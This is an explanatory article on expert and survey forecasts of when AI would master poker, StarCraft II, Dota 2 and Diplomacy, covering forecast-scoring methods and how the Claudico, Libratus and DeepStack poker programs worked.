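# Predicted and actual dates for superhuman AI play in poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

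## The four games and what it means to beat them

Between 2016 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems reached professional or expert level in four games: no-limit Texas hold'em poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat them at six-player poker in 2019. Also in 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and AlphaStar, from Google's DeepMind, reached the top league of StarCraft II. Cicero, from Facebook's parent company Meta, reached expert level in Diplomacy in 2022.

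Researchers, developers, players and forecasters had predicted when such results would come. Most of the results were achieved under special conditions, such as a reduced version of the game or a special interface through which the AI observed it, so a forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on whether those conditions count.

### What the players see and decide

All four are imperfect-information games, meaning that some relevant information is hidden from players, such as an opponent's cards, units or intentions. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are also real-time strategy games, in which all players build and fight continuously instead of taking turns.

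In Texas hold'em, the dealer gives each player two private cards, then lays out five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Two players must bet at the start, and the larger of these bets is called the big blind. On each turn, a player folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the current bet) or raises. In no-limit games, a player can raise by up to all their chips. The pot goes to the best hand still in play, or to the last player left if everyone else folds. Heads-up poker has two players, while the most common format has six. A hand takes well under a minute, so contests run to thousands of hands. Researchers measure skill in mbb/game, the number of thousandths of a big blind won per hand.

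A standard StarCraft II match has two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, constructs production buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and must send scouts to learn what the other side is preparing. Games last from a few minutes to an hour. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, put typical human speed at 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM), with professionals often spiking above 500. Players have to plan what to build for a battle ten minutes away while positioning dozens of individual units.

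Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five that lasts about 45 minutes. Each player picks one "hero" (there were 117 to choose from when OpenAI described its system) and controls it for the whole game, deciding where it goes, whom it attacks, when it uses its special abilities and what it buys with the gold it earns. The team that destroys the main structure in the enemy base wins. Teammates share what they see, but they can't see what is happening on the rest of the map.

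Diplomacy, a board game first sold in 1959, has no dice and no hidden pieces. Seven players run the great powers of Europe before the First World War on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are "supply centres" that support armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Every turn the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so each has to guess what the others will do. In the full-press version they first negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding. A full-press game can take an afternoon or a whole day. The no-press version bans messages, but *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) explains that players still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's attack to propose an alliance.

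Many Diplomacy games end in an agreed draw, so winning is judged by points. Under one common rule, set out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score across the seven players is always one seventh, about 14%, so a program can do far better than its opponents and still lose most of its games.

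### Why they looked harder than chess and Go

Part of the difficulty was the size of the games. A chess player has around 35 legal moves to choose from and a Go player around 250, in games of roughly 80 and 150 moves. Dota 2 has 8,000 to 80,000 available actions per step and some 20,000 steps per game, according to the comparison in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). For StarCraft, the number of choices per step depends on how they are counted. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues got about 10^8 from the mouse-and-keyboard interface, while Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, got about 10^26 from the format AlphaStar used. In Diplomacy, each unit has about 26 valid orders on average, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized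 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), so a player with ten units would have roughly 26^10, or about 10^14, combinations to choose from.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because heads-up no-limit poker is no bigger than Go. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives just over 10^160 decision points for heads-up no-limit poker and about 10^170 for Go. Poker is difficult because players cannot see each other's cards. The right move depends on which cards the opponent probably holds, which a player infers from the opponent's bets. But those bets depend on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards, so the reasoning is circular. A chess program can look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the position it reaches and work back, but a poker position has no such fixed value.

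Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Libratus and Pluribus, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* to show how hidden information can mislead a search program. One player chooses first, in secret. If the second player picks at random, all three choices look equally good to a program that plays first and searches one move ahead, so it may choose rock every time. The second player can then switch to paper and win every time. To be safe, the first player has to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance.

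The same logic leads to bluffing, and simple arithmetic gives the right amount. Suppose the pot holds $100, one player bets another $100 on the last round, and that player has either the best hand or nothing. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent should always fold, and the bettor wins nothing extra with strong hands. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 with probability *b* and loses $100 otherwise, for an average of 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is one third. The opponent profits by always calling if the share is higher and should fold if it is lower. A strong program has to keep such proportions across all the hands it might have, without letting the opponent see a pattern.

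A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, provided the players take turns in any favoured seat. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, because several equilibria may exist and players who each pick their own can end up with a combination that suits nobody. Six-player poker and Diplomacy both have this problem, and Diplomacy players also need allies to win and must work out whom to trust.

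Coordinating with teammates was a smaller obstacle for machines than for people. Five humans playing Dota 2 have to coordinate under pressure, whereas OpenAI ran five copies of one neural network on nearly identical information. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm treat Dota 2 as a two-player game.

Most of the systems learned largely through self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies or past versions of itself. In the simplest form, the program begins with random moves and becomes more likely to repeat whatever wins. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older ones in the remaining 20%. The older opponents matter because a program can otherwise cycle through strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, without getting better. Self-play can also leave weaknesses undiscovered, since copies of a program may never try an unusual plan that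 a human would soon think of. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on records of human games, then in a league that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

### From one win to unbeatable

Headlines tend to use "beats humans" for at least five different achievements. The most modest is beating one professional. AlphaStar won five games in a row against each of two professionals in December 2018, but lost a live game to one of them, MaNa, the following month, when it had a more restricted view of the map. Winning a short match against the best team in the world is more impressive, but Berner and colleagues write that one showmatch does not prove that a system can handle everything human players might try. They therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, and it lost 42 of 7,257 games.

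A high ranking is a different sort of evidence, because it measures results against typical opponents on the ladder. AlphaStar's final version rated above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe, so about 180 players could still have rated above it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* accurately stated in its subheading that the program beat all but the very best.

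"Superhuman" ought to mean reliably better than the best human players under stated rules. "Human-level" and "expert-level" are weaker, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used "human-level" for Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. "Unbeatable" is stronger than any of these. It describes a strategy against which no opponent can expect to profit, rather than a record of wins. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the University of Alberta program Cepheus earned the label in 2015, but at limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and is a much smaller game than no-limit. An unbeatable program need not win the most money, because a skilled human may take more from a weak player by exploiting that player's particular mistakes.

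### How many games are enough

A program exactly as good as its opponent would win two games out of two by luck a quarter of the time, and a program that loses 70% of its games would do so about once in eleven tries. Longer unbeaten runs rule out more of the low win rates. The last column below gives the lowest true win rate that would produce each run at least one time in twenty.

| Result | Chance if the sides are equal | Lowest win rate still plausible |
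|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.0001% | 86% |

The table treats each game as independent, which makes the program look stronger than it is. Human players study their losses, and anyone who finds a fixed weakness in a program can exploit it again. Thousands of wins against strangers are therefore weak evidence of how the program would do in a tenth game against a professional who has watched the first nine.

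Poker needs far larger samples because the cards add so much luck. In the main Pluribus experiment, the program won an average of 48 mbb/game over 10,000 hands played in 12 days. The standard error was 25 mbb/game, even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove some of the luck. With a $100 big blind, the average win is $4.80 a hand, with a 95% range from roughly nothing to $9.70.

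### The conditions attached to a result

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) groups the ways a match between human and machine can be unequal into seven dimensions: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. The arguments about the four games here have mostly been about the following.

- The version of the game. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items. A win at a reduced game may not carry over to the full one.
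- The game interface, meaning the channel through which a program sees and acts. Humans look at a screen and move a mouse. A program may instead receive a list of every visible unit with its exact health and position. Poker hardly has this problem, since a card is a card however one reads it.
- Speed and precision. Designers can cap a program's APM or delay its reactions, but Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that equal APM figures can mislead: humans pad their totals with throwaway commands, while AlphaStar saved its bursts for combat.
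- The choice of opponents. A professional may be well below the world's best, or may be playing an unfamiliar side.
- The time humans had to adapt. Garry Kasparov complained after losing to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 that its earlier games should have been available for study. In July 2019 Brown and Sandholm noted that humans had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs of the day once they had more practice against them.

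No neutral standard determines which of these conditions are fair. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this for real-time games, and they set AlphaStar's limits in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher. Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that a completely fair contest would need a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They are probably right, but for judging a forecast, it is more useful to ask whether a condition affects the skill the forecaster had in mind. For example, superhuman clicking matters a great deal to a prediction about strategy but hardly at all to one that was only about who wins.

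### Two ways to judge a forecast

Forecasts are usually judged by date. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster or panel gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The forecast was too late, meaning too pessimistic about AI, if the event comes before that date, and too early if it comes after. This requires deciding what counts as the event. In a 2016 expert survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a program would match the top StarCraft players by 2021, but the question specified a program that sees only video of the screen. Korzekwa therefore treated the forecast as still open in September 2019, months after AlphaStar's first wins over professionals. This strict reading requires a result to meet every condition in the question's wording, while a lenient reading accepts a result that meets the question's evident purpose.

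If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, half of all events should arrive before the median date and half after, so missing a median date is not in itself a mistake. A better test is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose two forecasters both name 2021 as their median for an event that happens in 2019. Both medians are two years late, but one forecaster had given the event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2019 and the other had given it 2%. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.36 and the second 0.96, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

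This second method needs forecasts that give probabilities for more than one date, and a developer's remark that a game is "ten years away" doesn't include any. The four games are also not independent tests, because the same advances in machine learning and computing power helped several of these systems. A forecaster who underrated those advances would tend to predict dates that were too late for all of those systems.

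## What AI researchers predicted in surveys from 2016 to 2023

Machine-learning researchers answered four surveys between 2016 and 2023 about when AI would master particular tasks. Three of the surveys included poker and StarCraft II. The 2016 survey is the most useful for judging forecasts because its respondents answered before Libratus or AlphaStar had played any professionals.

### Who answered in 2016

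*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, which made it less likely that only people with strong views would take part. Most respondents worked in universities. Respondents had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for those who did not reply.

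The respondents built machine learning systems, but they were not chosen for their knowledge of poker or StarCraft. The survey covered 32 milestones, each shown to a random subset of respondents. Thirty-seven people answered the question about poker and 24 answered the one about StarCraft, the fewest for any milestone.

Poker and StarCraft ranked among the easier tasks. In the combined forecast, only the puzzle game Angry Birds came before poker. StarCraft was fourth, just after folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee.

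### What the questions asked

The poker question read, in full, "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The World Series is a yearly festival of tournaments, and its best-known event is no-limit Texas hold'em with thousands of entrants. The question does not specify an event or a level of skill, so respondents had to decide how strong the program had to be. Luck matters so much in a single tournament that the winner is rarely the best player in the field, so a program could be good enough to win without being superhuman.

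The 2018 paper printed only part of the StarCraft question. In its table of milestones, the sentence reads "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50" and then runs straight into a description of the game. The preprint of the same title by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) cuts it off at the same point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report by Grace, Stewart and colleagues on the 2023 survey, gives the rest in an appendix. In that version, the program has to win at least 50% of the time, "given a video of the screen".

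An unmarked percent sign probably cut the text off. In LaTeX, the typesetting system behind most machine-learning papers, such a sign hides the rest of its line, and the text breaks off exactly where a percent sign belongs. The video requirement was probably not added later. Grace and her co-authors made minor edits to some descriptions between 2016 and 2022, but Korzekwa was already citing the requirement in 2019.

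The missing words change the task, because they rule out a game interface that gives the program a list of units. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly describes AlphaStar as using video input, even though two of the team had helped write the 2018 survey paper. AlphaStar took its data directly from the game.

For every milestone, respondents estimated when the task would become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

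Under that definition, a task becomes feasible before anyone completes it. If a lab finishes a poker program in July after eight months of work, the task was feasible by the previous November at the latest. A successful demonstration can therefore prove that a forecast was too late, but the lack of one cannot prove that a forecast was too early, because perhaps nobody with enough money tried. For example, the 2016 respondents expected the Angry Birds task to be feasible by about 2020, but no program had completed it when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022. They thought it might already be feasible, because mostly academic labs with modest computing power had entered the Angry Birds contest, but the contest's organisers doubted this.

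### Two ways of asking

For each question, some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* version). Others estimated the chance of success by three future dates (the *fixed-years* version). Grace and her co-authors give those dates as 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, but the table of raw answers in Zhang and colleagues has 10, 20 and 50, as do the later surveys that repeated the question.

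The median answers were as follows.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 5 | 10 | 55% | 85% | 97% |

The left half of the table comes from the fixed-probabilities group, who named dates, and the right half from the fixed-years group, who named probabilities. Both versions of the question measure the same beliefs, so the halves should agree, but they differ widely. For poker, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance within five and a half years, while the fixed-years group gave only 70% within ten. For StarCraft, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance within ten years and the fixed-years group only 55%.

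The same effect appears in all the surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The fixed-probabilities group estimated a 50% chance of this within 17 years, and the fixed-years group estimated a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody has shown which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so the survey teams give both equal weight.

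Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. In the spring of 2016, at least one respondent thought there was a 90% chance that a winning poker program was already feasible, while another gave it no chance within 20 years. Of the 12 people who named dates for StarCraft, one thought the chance of success would reach 50% in two years, and another thought that would take 60.

### From three answers to one date

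To combine the two versions, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the chance of success by every future date. They used a gamma curve, which starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers define it. The *shape* controls how tightly the rise bunches around one date, and the *scale* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time. Their product is the average wait. For each respondent, the team chose the shape and scale that made the curve fit the three answers as closely as possible.

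The earliest date the fixed-years group saw was ten years away, so their probabilities for earlier years have to come from the fitted curve. For someone who gave the median answers for poker (70%, 90% and 99%), the best-fitting curve crosses 50% after about five and a half years, nearly twice the three years that the other group gave. For StarCraft, the same method gives about nine years, compared with the other group's five.

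Grace and her co-authors then merged the individual curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. Their forecast is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. The choice of method affects the date. Suppose three people put the chance of AI achieving a task within three years at 75%, 50% and 1%. The middle person's 50% date is exactly three years away, but the mean probability at that point is only 42%, so the group's date is later. A few sceptics can delay an averaged forecast in this way, and some sceptics answered the poker question.

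For their reanalysis, Zhang and colleagues preferred to build one curve from the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales. They cite research that found this method more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. It can still produce odd results because it takes the two medians separately. For example, if three respondents have shapes of 1, 4 and 3 and scales of 4, 1 and 3, their average waits are 4, 4 and 9 years. The median shape and median scale are both 3, so the combined curve has an average wait of 9 years, the same as the outlier's.

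The same 2016 answers therefore yield several dates for a 50% chance.

| Method | Poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer of people who named dates | 3 years (mid-2019) | 5 years (mid-2021) |
| Average of all curves, as published in 2018 | 3.6 years (about the start of 2020) | 6 years (mid-2022) |
| Average of all curves, recalculated by Zhang and colleagues | early 2020 | mid-2022 |
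| Median shape and median scale, Zhang and colleagues | mid-2021 | spring 2023 |

For poker, the first figure in the table is the simplest because it involves no fitted curve, though it uses only 20 of the 37 respondents. Adding the other 17 makes the predicted date about seven months later, and changing how the curves are merged makes it later again by well over a year. Zhang and colleagues write that the 2016 panel expected poker in the middle of 2021, about two years after Pluribus, but most of that gap comes from how the curves are merged. If Pluribus counts, the first figure is almost exactly right.

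The method also affects how confident the panel appears. With averaged curves, the middle half of the probability for StarCraft runs from late 2018 to early 2033. With median shapes and scales, it runs from mid-2020 to early 2027. The first method gives poker a chance of somewhat over 40% by July 2019, and the second gives it just under 25%. Anyone scoring the panel on the probability it gave to the actual outcome has to choose between these figures, and the respondents stated neither.

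### The 2019 survey

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They contacted 2,652 people, of whom 524 responded and 296 gave usable forecasts. They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016.

This survey repeated 18 of the 32 earlier milestones, but not those for poker or StarCraft. The team left out poker because they considered that Pluribus had achieved that milestone in July. The paper doesn't explain why StarCraft was left out. The survey's changes to other questions still show how much the 2016 dates depended on the wording of the questions.

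One change replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which outsiders can check. The new standard is harder to meet because a lab must do the work and announce it, so researchers' dates should have moved later if their views of the technology had stayed the same.

The 2019 survey also changed the fixed years from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. In 2016, people who named dates put laundry folding five and a half years away, while those given fixed years put the chance at 55% within ten. In 2019, the fixed-year group gave the earlier forecast, with a 50% chance within five years, while people who named dates said ten years. The answers for Angry Birds reversed in the same way, but less sharply. Each laundry group had fewer than 20 people, so chance may explain part of this, but it looks as if people's answers shift towards the years printed in the question. If so, the long horizons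 in 2016 made poker and StarCraft seem further off than respondents thought, and the simple medians of three and five years are the better guide to their beliefs.

### Why poker moved to 2027

In 2022, Katja Grace, Zach Stein-Perlman and colleagues asked a new sample of NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors about the 2016 milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the StarCraft milestone would be feasible by 2025 and the poker milestone by 2027, although Pluribus had already beaten elite poker professionals in 2019. The forecast for poker was about five years away, compared with 3.6 years in the 2016 survey.

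The essayist Scott Alexander reads this as a sign that respondents were hardly forecasting at all. On this view, they give the same habitual number of years whenever someone asks about a certain kind of task. The predicted date would then move one year later with each year that passes, and it would carry little information about the technology.

Some other milestones fit Alexander's argument. In 2016 the panel expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as human operators in about 6.0 years, and in 2019 a new panel expected it in about 6.1. The forecast dates for Angry Birds, laundry, translation and history essays also moved later between those two surveys, though the stricter wording in 2019 could explain some of that. But the other 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier. The forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2060 to 2031.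 StarCraft does not fit the argument either, since the forecast fell from six years away in 2016 to about three in 2022. At most, the argument about a stock distance applies to tasks that people already thought were a few years away.

Another explanation is that questions about finished tasks confuse people. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 milestone in the later list, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. Someone who had never heard of Pluribus would assume that a task on a list of future milestones was still open. Someone who had heard of it might conclude that the question meant something harder, such as entering the real tournament and outlasting thousands of people. Both would name a future date. This also explains why poker's predicted date ended up later than StarCraft's, when in 2016 it had been much earlier. In 2022, AI had arguably still not achieved the StarCraft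 milestone, which specified playing from a video of the screen, so 2025 was a sensible answer to the question as worded.

The fitted curves would make the problem worse, because a gamma curve begins on the day of the survey and can't represent an event that has already happened. If a respondent is nearly sure that a poker program already exists but writes 95% for "within ten years", the simplest gamma curve through that answer reaches 50% a little over two years after the survey. Even a well-informed panel would produce a date in the future unless its members answered with complete certainty.

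I think confusion and curve-fitting explain the 2027 date for poker better than a habit of answering with a default number of years does, though nobody has asked the respondents what they were thinking. Under any of these explanations, 2027 is not a real prediction about poker, and it would be a mistake to count it as a forecast that missed by eight years. It is better evidence of how carefully people answer such surveys, and so a reason to trust the 2016 dates less too.

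### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues ran the largest of the surveys in October 2023, collecting 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at six venues, a response rate of 15%. Each task received around 250 estimates, about ten times as many as StarCraft had in 2016. The poker question was worded as before. Respondents again put the 50% date for both poker and StarCraft in the future, within the next ten years.

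"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" charts the exact forecast dates and tests how far they had moved since 2022. Poker came about a year closer, with a 95% range from 1.4 years further away to 3.5 years closer. StarCraft moved about half a year further away, with a range from 1.8 years further to 0.9 years closer. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Over the same period, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only 14 months apart, too close to show whether researchers were holding to a fixed date or to a fixed number of years ahead. The two habits would produce forecasts only about one year apart, which is small beside the uncertainty in the poker figure.

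The list grew to 39 tasks in 2023, but none of the seven additions was a game. Dota 2 and Diplomacy are not on the 2016, 2019 or 2023 lists, so predictions about them have to come from developers, players and individual forecasters.

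## Two-player poker: DeepStack and Libratus, 2016–2017

The surveys asked about winning the World Series of Poker, where many people share a table. Poker researchers were working on the narrower goal of beating the best specialists at heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico tried in the spring of 2015 and lost. Its successor, Libratus, won clearly less than two years later, a few weeks after another program, DeepStack, had beaten a more mixed group of professionals.

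### Claudico's disputed tie

Claudico played 80,000 hands between 24 April and 8 May 2015 against four heads-up specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The four players finished a combined 732,713 chips ahead, which is 92 mbb/game at a big blind of 100 chips. Carnegie Mellon nevertheless called the result a "statistical tie" in its press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). In the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015), Polk doubted that the scientists would have called it a tie if their program had been ahead.

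The organisers had already reduced the role of luck by dealing mirrored hands. They paired the humans, put the partners in separate rooms, and gave one partner the cards that Claudico held against the other. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) uses an example to show why this helps. If one human wins $5,000 with aces against the program's kings, the human seems to have played better. But if the program wins $10,000 with the aces against the partner's kings, it has won more with the same cards.

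Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, called the result a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Two equally strong sides would end up at least this far apart between 5% and 10% of the time. "Tie" is a poor description of the result because Claudico's estimated loss was 92 mbb/game, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The same win rate over 120,000 hands would have been significant at the 95% level, and the organisers chose that length for the rematch.

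### What people expected next

After the match, in May 2015, Michael Bowling, who led the University of Alberta's poker group, told the Los Angeles Times that mastery of no-limit was one to three years away. Libratus won in January 2017, within that range. Bowling's is the best dated forecast for heads-up poker, although he was partly predicting the work of his own group, which went on to build DeepStack.

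The players also expected to lose eventually. Les was struck by how much Claudico had improved on its predecessor in eight months. He gave no date, but Spice and Watts inferred in the press release that the program might need only one more year to become clearly better than the professionals. That date was about eight months too early.

Bettors were much more sceptical when the rematch began. In *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, Spice (2017) cites Sandholm as saying that international betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus. Ignoring the bookmakers' margin, those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of a Libratus win. Because Libratus won, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 to 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, though one upset does not prove that the odds were unreasonable. The public had also seen little of the new program. Les compared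 it to someone who had practised for years in Antarctica and was only now starting to play other people.

Unlike the bettors, the casino's general manager suggested before the match, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*, that the odds might favour the computer. Les found the result hard to predict.

### How a program learns from regret

Libratus and DeepStack both try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and both use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). This is a form of self-play in which a program keeps a running score, called regret, for every action it could take at every decision. Regret measures how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of choices. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the version that Libratus used:

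1. The program deals a simulated hand and picks one side to learn. The other side plays by its current probabilities.
2. At each of the learner's decisions, the program tries every action and plays each one out to the end of the hand.
3. It averages the results, weighting each by how often the learner currently chooses that action.
4. It adds the difference between each action's result and this average to the action's regret, and passes the average back to the previous decision.
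5. The two sides swap roles and the program deals again.

Programs usually turn regrets into choices by *regret matching*, which picks each action in proportion to its regret and ignores any action whose regret is zero or negative. Suppose a player must fold, call or raise, and starts with no regrets, so all three are equally likely. The amounts below are invented.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
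| Game 1: chance of choosing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Game 1: result | −$100 | +$200 | +$500 |
| Regret after game 1 | −300 | 0 | +300 |
| Game 2: chance of choosing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Game 2: result | −$100 | −$200 | −$700 |
| Total regret after game 2 | +300 | +500 | +300 |
| Game 3: chance of choosing | 3/11 | 5/11 | 3/11 |

In game 1 the weighted average is $200, so raising did $300 better than average and folding did $300 worse. Only raising has positive regret, so the player always raises in game 2. This time the opponent has a strong hand. Because the player always raises, the average is the result of raising, −$700, and folding would have been $600 better. The player therefore mixes all three actions in game 3.

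These probabilities can vary widely from game to game, so the program plays their average. After three games, the average is 20% fold, 26% call and 54% raise. Over millions of games, the average regret for every action approaches zero. Neither side could then have done noticeably better with any other fixed strategy, so in a two-player game the averages form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The method is called counterfactual because it evaluates each decision as though the player had set out to reach that point in the game. Without this assumption, the program would learn almost nothing about situations it currently avoids.

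Libratus learned about three times as fast by often skipping actions that had done very badly. Once an action's regret *R* fell below a threshold *C*, the program explored it with probability *K*/(*K* + *C* − *R*), where *K* is a positive constant. An action whose regret was 9*K* below the threshold would be explored about one time in ten.

### The three parts of Libratus

Heads-up no-limit has far too many decision points for CFR to visit them all even once. The researchers therefore had Libratus solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. It allows only certain bet sizes and, in the last two betting rounds, treats similar hands as identical. The 2.4 billion possible hands in the final round are sorted into 1.25 million groups. The solution is the *blueprint*, a complete strategy that is detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones. According to Spice, computing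 it took about 15 million core hours on a supercomputer (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour).

Claudico had shown the problem with relying on such a simplification. If an opponent made a bet that was missing from the abstraction, Claudico treated it as one of the nearest sizes, chosen partly at random. By the formula Ganzfried gives, a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500 had a one in six chance of being treated as no bet. The errors built up during a hand. In one case, Claudico had put nearly 10,000 chips into the pot but was using a strategy computed for about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, which had about a 33% chance of beating the opponent's pair of nines, when a 25% chance would have made calling profitable. Polk saw these errors as the program's biggest weakness.

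The second part of Libratus, *subgame solving*, largely fixed this. When a hand reached the third betting round, or earlier if no more betting was possible, Libratus computed a new and much finer strategy for the rest of the hand. If the opponent then made an unexpected bet, Libratus added that exact bet to the subgame and solved it again. Claudico had done something similar, but only in the last round, and it assumed the opponent had played by the blueprint until then. An opponent who plays differently can exploit this assumption.

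Libratus mostly used a safer method. For example, an opponent with two kings might expect to win $300 from this point under the blueprint. While Libratus computes the new strategy, it gives a simulated opponent with that hand a choice between taking the $300 and playing on. If the new strategy is too weak against kings, the simulated opponent wins more by playing on, so the computation has to correct the weakness. Libratus makes the same check for every hand the opponent could hold. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimated values are wrong by at most Δ, the final strategy loses at most 2Δ more to a perfect opponent than the best achievable strategy would.

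They tested the idea on small poker games where they could calculate exactly how much a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. In one game, solving without the safety check raised the loss from 41 to 397 mbb/game, while the safe method lowered it to 10. In a separate test with bets missing from the abstraction, the loss was 1,465 mbb/game with rounding and 119 with safe solving during play.

The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. Each evening, a program chose three opening-round bet sizes, favoring those that the humans had used most and that were furthest from any size in the abstraction. It computed responses to them on the supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning. Libratus did not study individual opponents or look for mistakes in their play. In *Science AMA Series* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, its developers said that it never looked at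 the cards its opponents revealed.

### How DeepStack differed

DeepStack came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. It computed a fresh strategy at every decision instead of relying on a precomputed blueprint. As chess programs had long done, it looked only a few actions ahead and estimated what would follow. It made these estimates with a neural network.

A poker position has no single value, so Moravčík and colleagues had the network estimate a value for each hand that each player might hold. The network's inputs were the pot, the shared cards and the probability of each possible hand. To train it, they generated 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card and solved them with CFR. They used the resulting network to solve another million situations after the third card, and trained a second network on those.

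Between decisions, DeepStack stored only the probability of each hand it might have, given its play so far, and the amount the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. These two lists were enough for it to continue consistently without storing its earlier strategy. DeepStack also considered only a few bet sizes for itself, which reduced each calculation to about 10^7 decision points. A single consumer graphics card could solve that in under five seconds.

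DeepStack could respond to an opponent's exact bet from the start of a hand. Libratus usually had to round bets in the first two rounds. Its live calculations always ran to the end of the hand, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that this took too much computation that early. DeepStack also needed less computation to prepare. Its largest batch of training data took a little over 175 core years, or about 1.5 million core hours, a tenth of what Libratus used.

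### DeepStack against 33 professionals

Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack over the internet. DeepStack won 492 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 220.

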